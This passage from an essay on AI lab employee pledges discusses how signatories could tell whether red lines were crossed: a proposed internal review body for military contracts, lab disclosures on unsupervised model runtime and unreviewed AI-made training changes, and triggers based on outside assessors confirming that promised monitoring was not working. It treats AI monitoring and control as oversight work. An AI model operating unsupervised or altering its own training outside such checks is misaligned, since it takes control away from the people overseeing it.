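A review body could also report to employees instead of the public. Alex Turner, then a research scientist at Google DeepMind, designed one in early 2026, when the Pentagon was pressing AI companies to accept military contracts that allowed any lawful use. His 25-page proposal had two red lines for government contracts: no use of force without human control over each engagement, and no AI profiling of people who were not already specific subjects of investigation.

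A seven-member body would have judged whether contracts complied. At least four members would have come from AI research and two from teams working with the public sector, with one place for an outside discipline such as law or ethics. The members would have seen full contract terms and normally had ten business days to review a risky contract before Google signed it. Two or three members would have held security clearances so they could read classified details and give the others an unclassified summary.

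If the body found a contract non-compliant, the chief scientist or the chief executive could still have gone ahead with it, but would have had to explain why in writing within 30 days. The explanation would have stayed confidential, but all employees who worked on the relevant AI would have received an annual report of how many times leadership had overruled a finding and whether the body still disagreed after reading the explanation.

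A pledge could use that number as its trigger: "The yearly report shows at least one override." Any recipient can check this, and a report to all AI employees creates nearly as much common knowledge among them as a public event. But the number could be almost a year old, and it would not show which contract was involved, so signatories who cared only about autonomous weapons might walk out over a profiling dispute.

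Turner included a faster route for employees assigned to a government deployment, who could have asked whether it complied and received an answer within ten business days. If the answer was "non-compliant, leadership override", it would also have named the red line concerned, and Google could not have required the employee to keep working on the project. Only the person who asked would have received the answer, so each signatory on the project would have had to ask separately. None of the assessors at Anthropic or OpenAI has promised employees anything like this route.

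He also tried to make it hard for Google to dissolve the body quietly. Google would have had to give employees 30 days' notice before dissolving it, and to disclose any unresolved findings of non-compliance. If the members decided that Google was obstructing their work and Google did not fix the problem within 15 days, they would have told the same employees within a day.

Google did not adopt the proposal. By Turner's account, he sent it to Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, who passed it to senior policy staff, and it went no further. Google then signed a Pentagon deal, reported in late April 2026, which Turner says has no restrictions on autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. He resigned and later published the framework for other companies to use. A company could promise to follow its rules, but nobody has tested whether leaders would respect them under pressure.

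### Figures that would let signatories check for themselves

Signatories would need assessors less if labs published more about their internal models. The disclosures that Charnock and colleagues recommended in April 2026 would help more with some red lines than with others.

| What the lab would disclose | Red line it bears on | What signatories still couldn't tell |
|---|---|---|
| How far its internal models surpass its public ones | Secretly keeping a much stronger model | Whether the model has working safeguards |
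| How long internal models work without human direction | Leaving AI unsupervised for longer than a set time | What the model did in that time |
| What share of internal computing they use | Relying heavily on an unreleased model | Whether that reliance is dangerous |
| How many changes to the training process a human expert reviews | Letting AI alter training without human review | Whether the reviews were careful |

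The last of these would come closest to settling the matter. If a lab reported that it had made 1,000 changes to its training process and that human experts had reviewed 900, any signatory could see that 100 had not been reviewed. Someone would still have to define a "change", because a lab could otherwise combine many small changes into one large change that an expert had only glanced at.

For the first three, the pledge would have to set a number, such as 24 hours of unsupervised work. A lab could then stop just short of it or choose a flattering measure. Anthropic's "not yet by a factor of 2" accurately reported its central estimate but gave readers a poor idea of how close the company was to the threshold. An assessor who had seen the underlying data could warn readers about this.

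None of the four would show whether a promised safeguard was working on a given day. To tell whether that red line had been crossed, signatories would need either an additional disclosure or a statement from someone who had checked the safeguard.

### A trigger based on an assessor's statement

In the earlier example, a lab starts using a model internally on March 1, but the monitoring it promised doesn't work until June 1. A trigger could read: "A named assessor states publicly that the lab used a model internally before the promised safeguards were working." This trigger has much less basis risk than one based on a release, because the assessor has examined the conduct itself. Signatories only have to check whether the assessor has made the statement, not judge the evidence themselves.

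The trigger will fail if the assessor's work doesn't cover the red line. At OpenAI in December 2026, METR was due to study one training run and Transluce the company's alignment tests, so neither would necessarily notice that the monitoring for a model in everyday use was late. Apollo would have a better chance, since its work covers internal deployment. Drafters should therefore read the published scope of each assessor's work and name an assessor whose work covers the red line. If no such assessor exists, they should use a different trigger, and signatories should not treat the lack of a statement as evidence that the red line hasn't been crossed.

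Redacting an assessor's evidence need not stop the pledge from working, because the trigger depends only on the assessor's conclusion. Anthropic removed most of METR's best evidence, but METR still published its conclusion. A ban on publishing any results about internal models, like the one Transluce accepted, is a much more serious obstacle. The pledge could include a second clause for cases where the assessor states that the lab kept it from answering. Because the lab might have an innocent reason, such as protecting a customer's confidential data, this clause should have signers question the lab publicly before they consider a walkout.

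Drafters also have to decide how sure the assessor must be. METR wrote that it was "plausible" that Anthropic's models had crossed the early warning threshold. A trigger that required METR to state that they had crossed it would not have been met, while one that required only plausibility would have been met even though METR considered the company's catastrophic risks low. "More likely than not" is a reasonable middle standard. The choice matters less if the trigger concerns a dated fact, such as whether monitoring was running on March 1, than if it concerns an estimate that could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3.

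An assessor's confirmation could easily come too late for the trigger to work. If an assessor arrived on March 1 and worked as fast as METR did at Anthropic, it would publish 85 days later, on May 25, only a week before the monitoring worked. If the lab also had 30 days to fix the problem before publication, signatories would not read about it until June 24. Drafters could ask the assessor to publish findings about a single safeguard separately, since a short notice should take less time than a full assessment.

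The lab can also end the assessor's access or not renew it. Transluce's first pilot lasts six weeks, and Transluce and OpenAI intend to do a larger assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details. A gap between the two would be ordinary scheduling, but signatories would have reason to worry if OpenAI ended the pilot after three weeks. The pledge should therefore list the end of access as a warning sign only if it comes before the agreed date. Drafters should also check that the assessor is free to announce that it has lost access, because the sign is only useful if it can.

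Finally, assessors have no obligation to answer signatories' questions. Under METR's confidentiality measures, only the researchers directly involved may know about non-public models, and they refer to those models by code name (METR, 2026). An employee who asked METR whether her lab had crossed a red line should expect it to decline to answer. At least at Anthropic, she may be able to give METR information, but she can't require it to investigate her report or tell her what it finds.

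Signatories could ask an assessor to state in every report whether each promised safeguard was working throughout the period examined, answering "yes", "no" or "unable to tell". A regular answer would make it harder for a crossing to go unnoticed. But the assessor might well decline. If everyone knew that a "no" would start a walkout, the lab would have a strong reason to keep the assessor away from the evidence, and an assessor who wanted to be invited back would have a reason to answer "unable to tell". METR takes no money from Anthropic for its work there, which removes one kind of pressure, but it still needs Anthropic's permission to do the work.

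This problem may be the hardest to fix through better drafting, because it gets worse as the pledge becomes more powerful. Naming two assessors would help somewhat, since the lab would have to obstruct both. A smaller first response would also help, because an assessor may be more willing to report a crossing if employees would respond with a public question rather than an immediate mass walkout.

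With these changes, the trigger might read: "The trigger is met if Apollo Research or METR states publicly that the lab more likely than not used a model internally while a promised safeguard was not working. If either organization states that the lab kept it from answering, or loses access before the agreed date, signatories will publicly ask the lab whether its safeguards are working. If the lab does not confirm within 14 days that they are, the trigger is also met."
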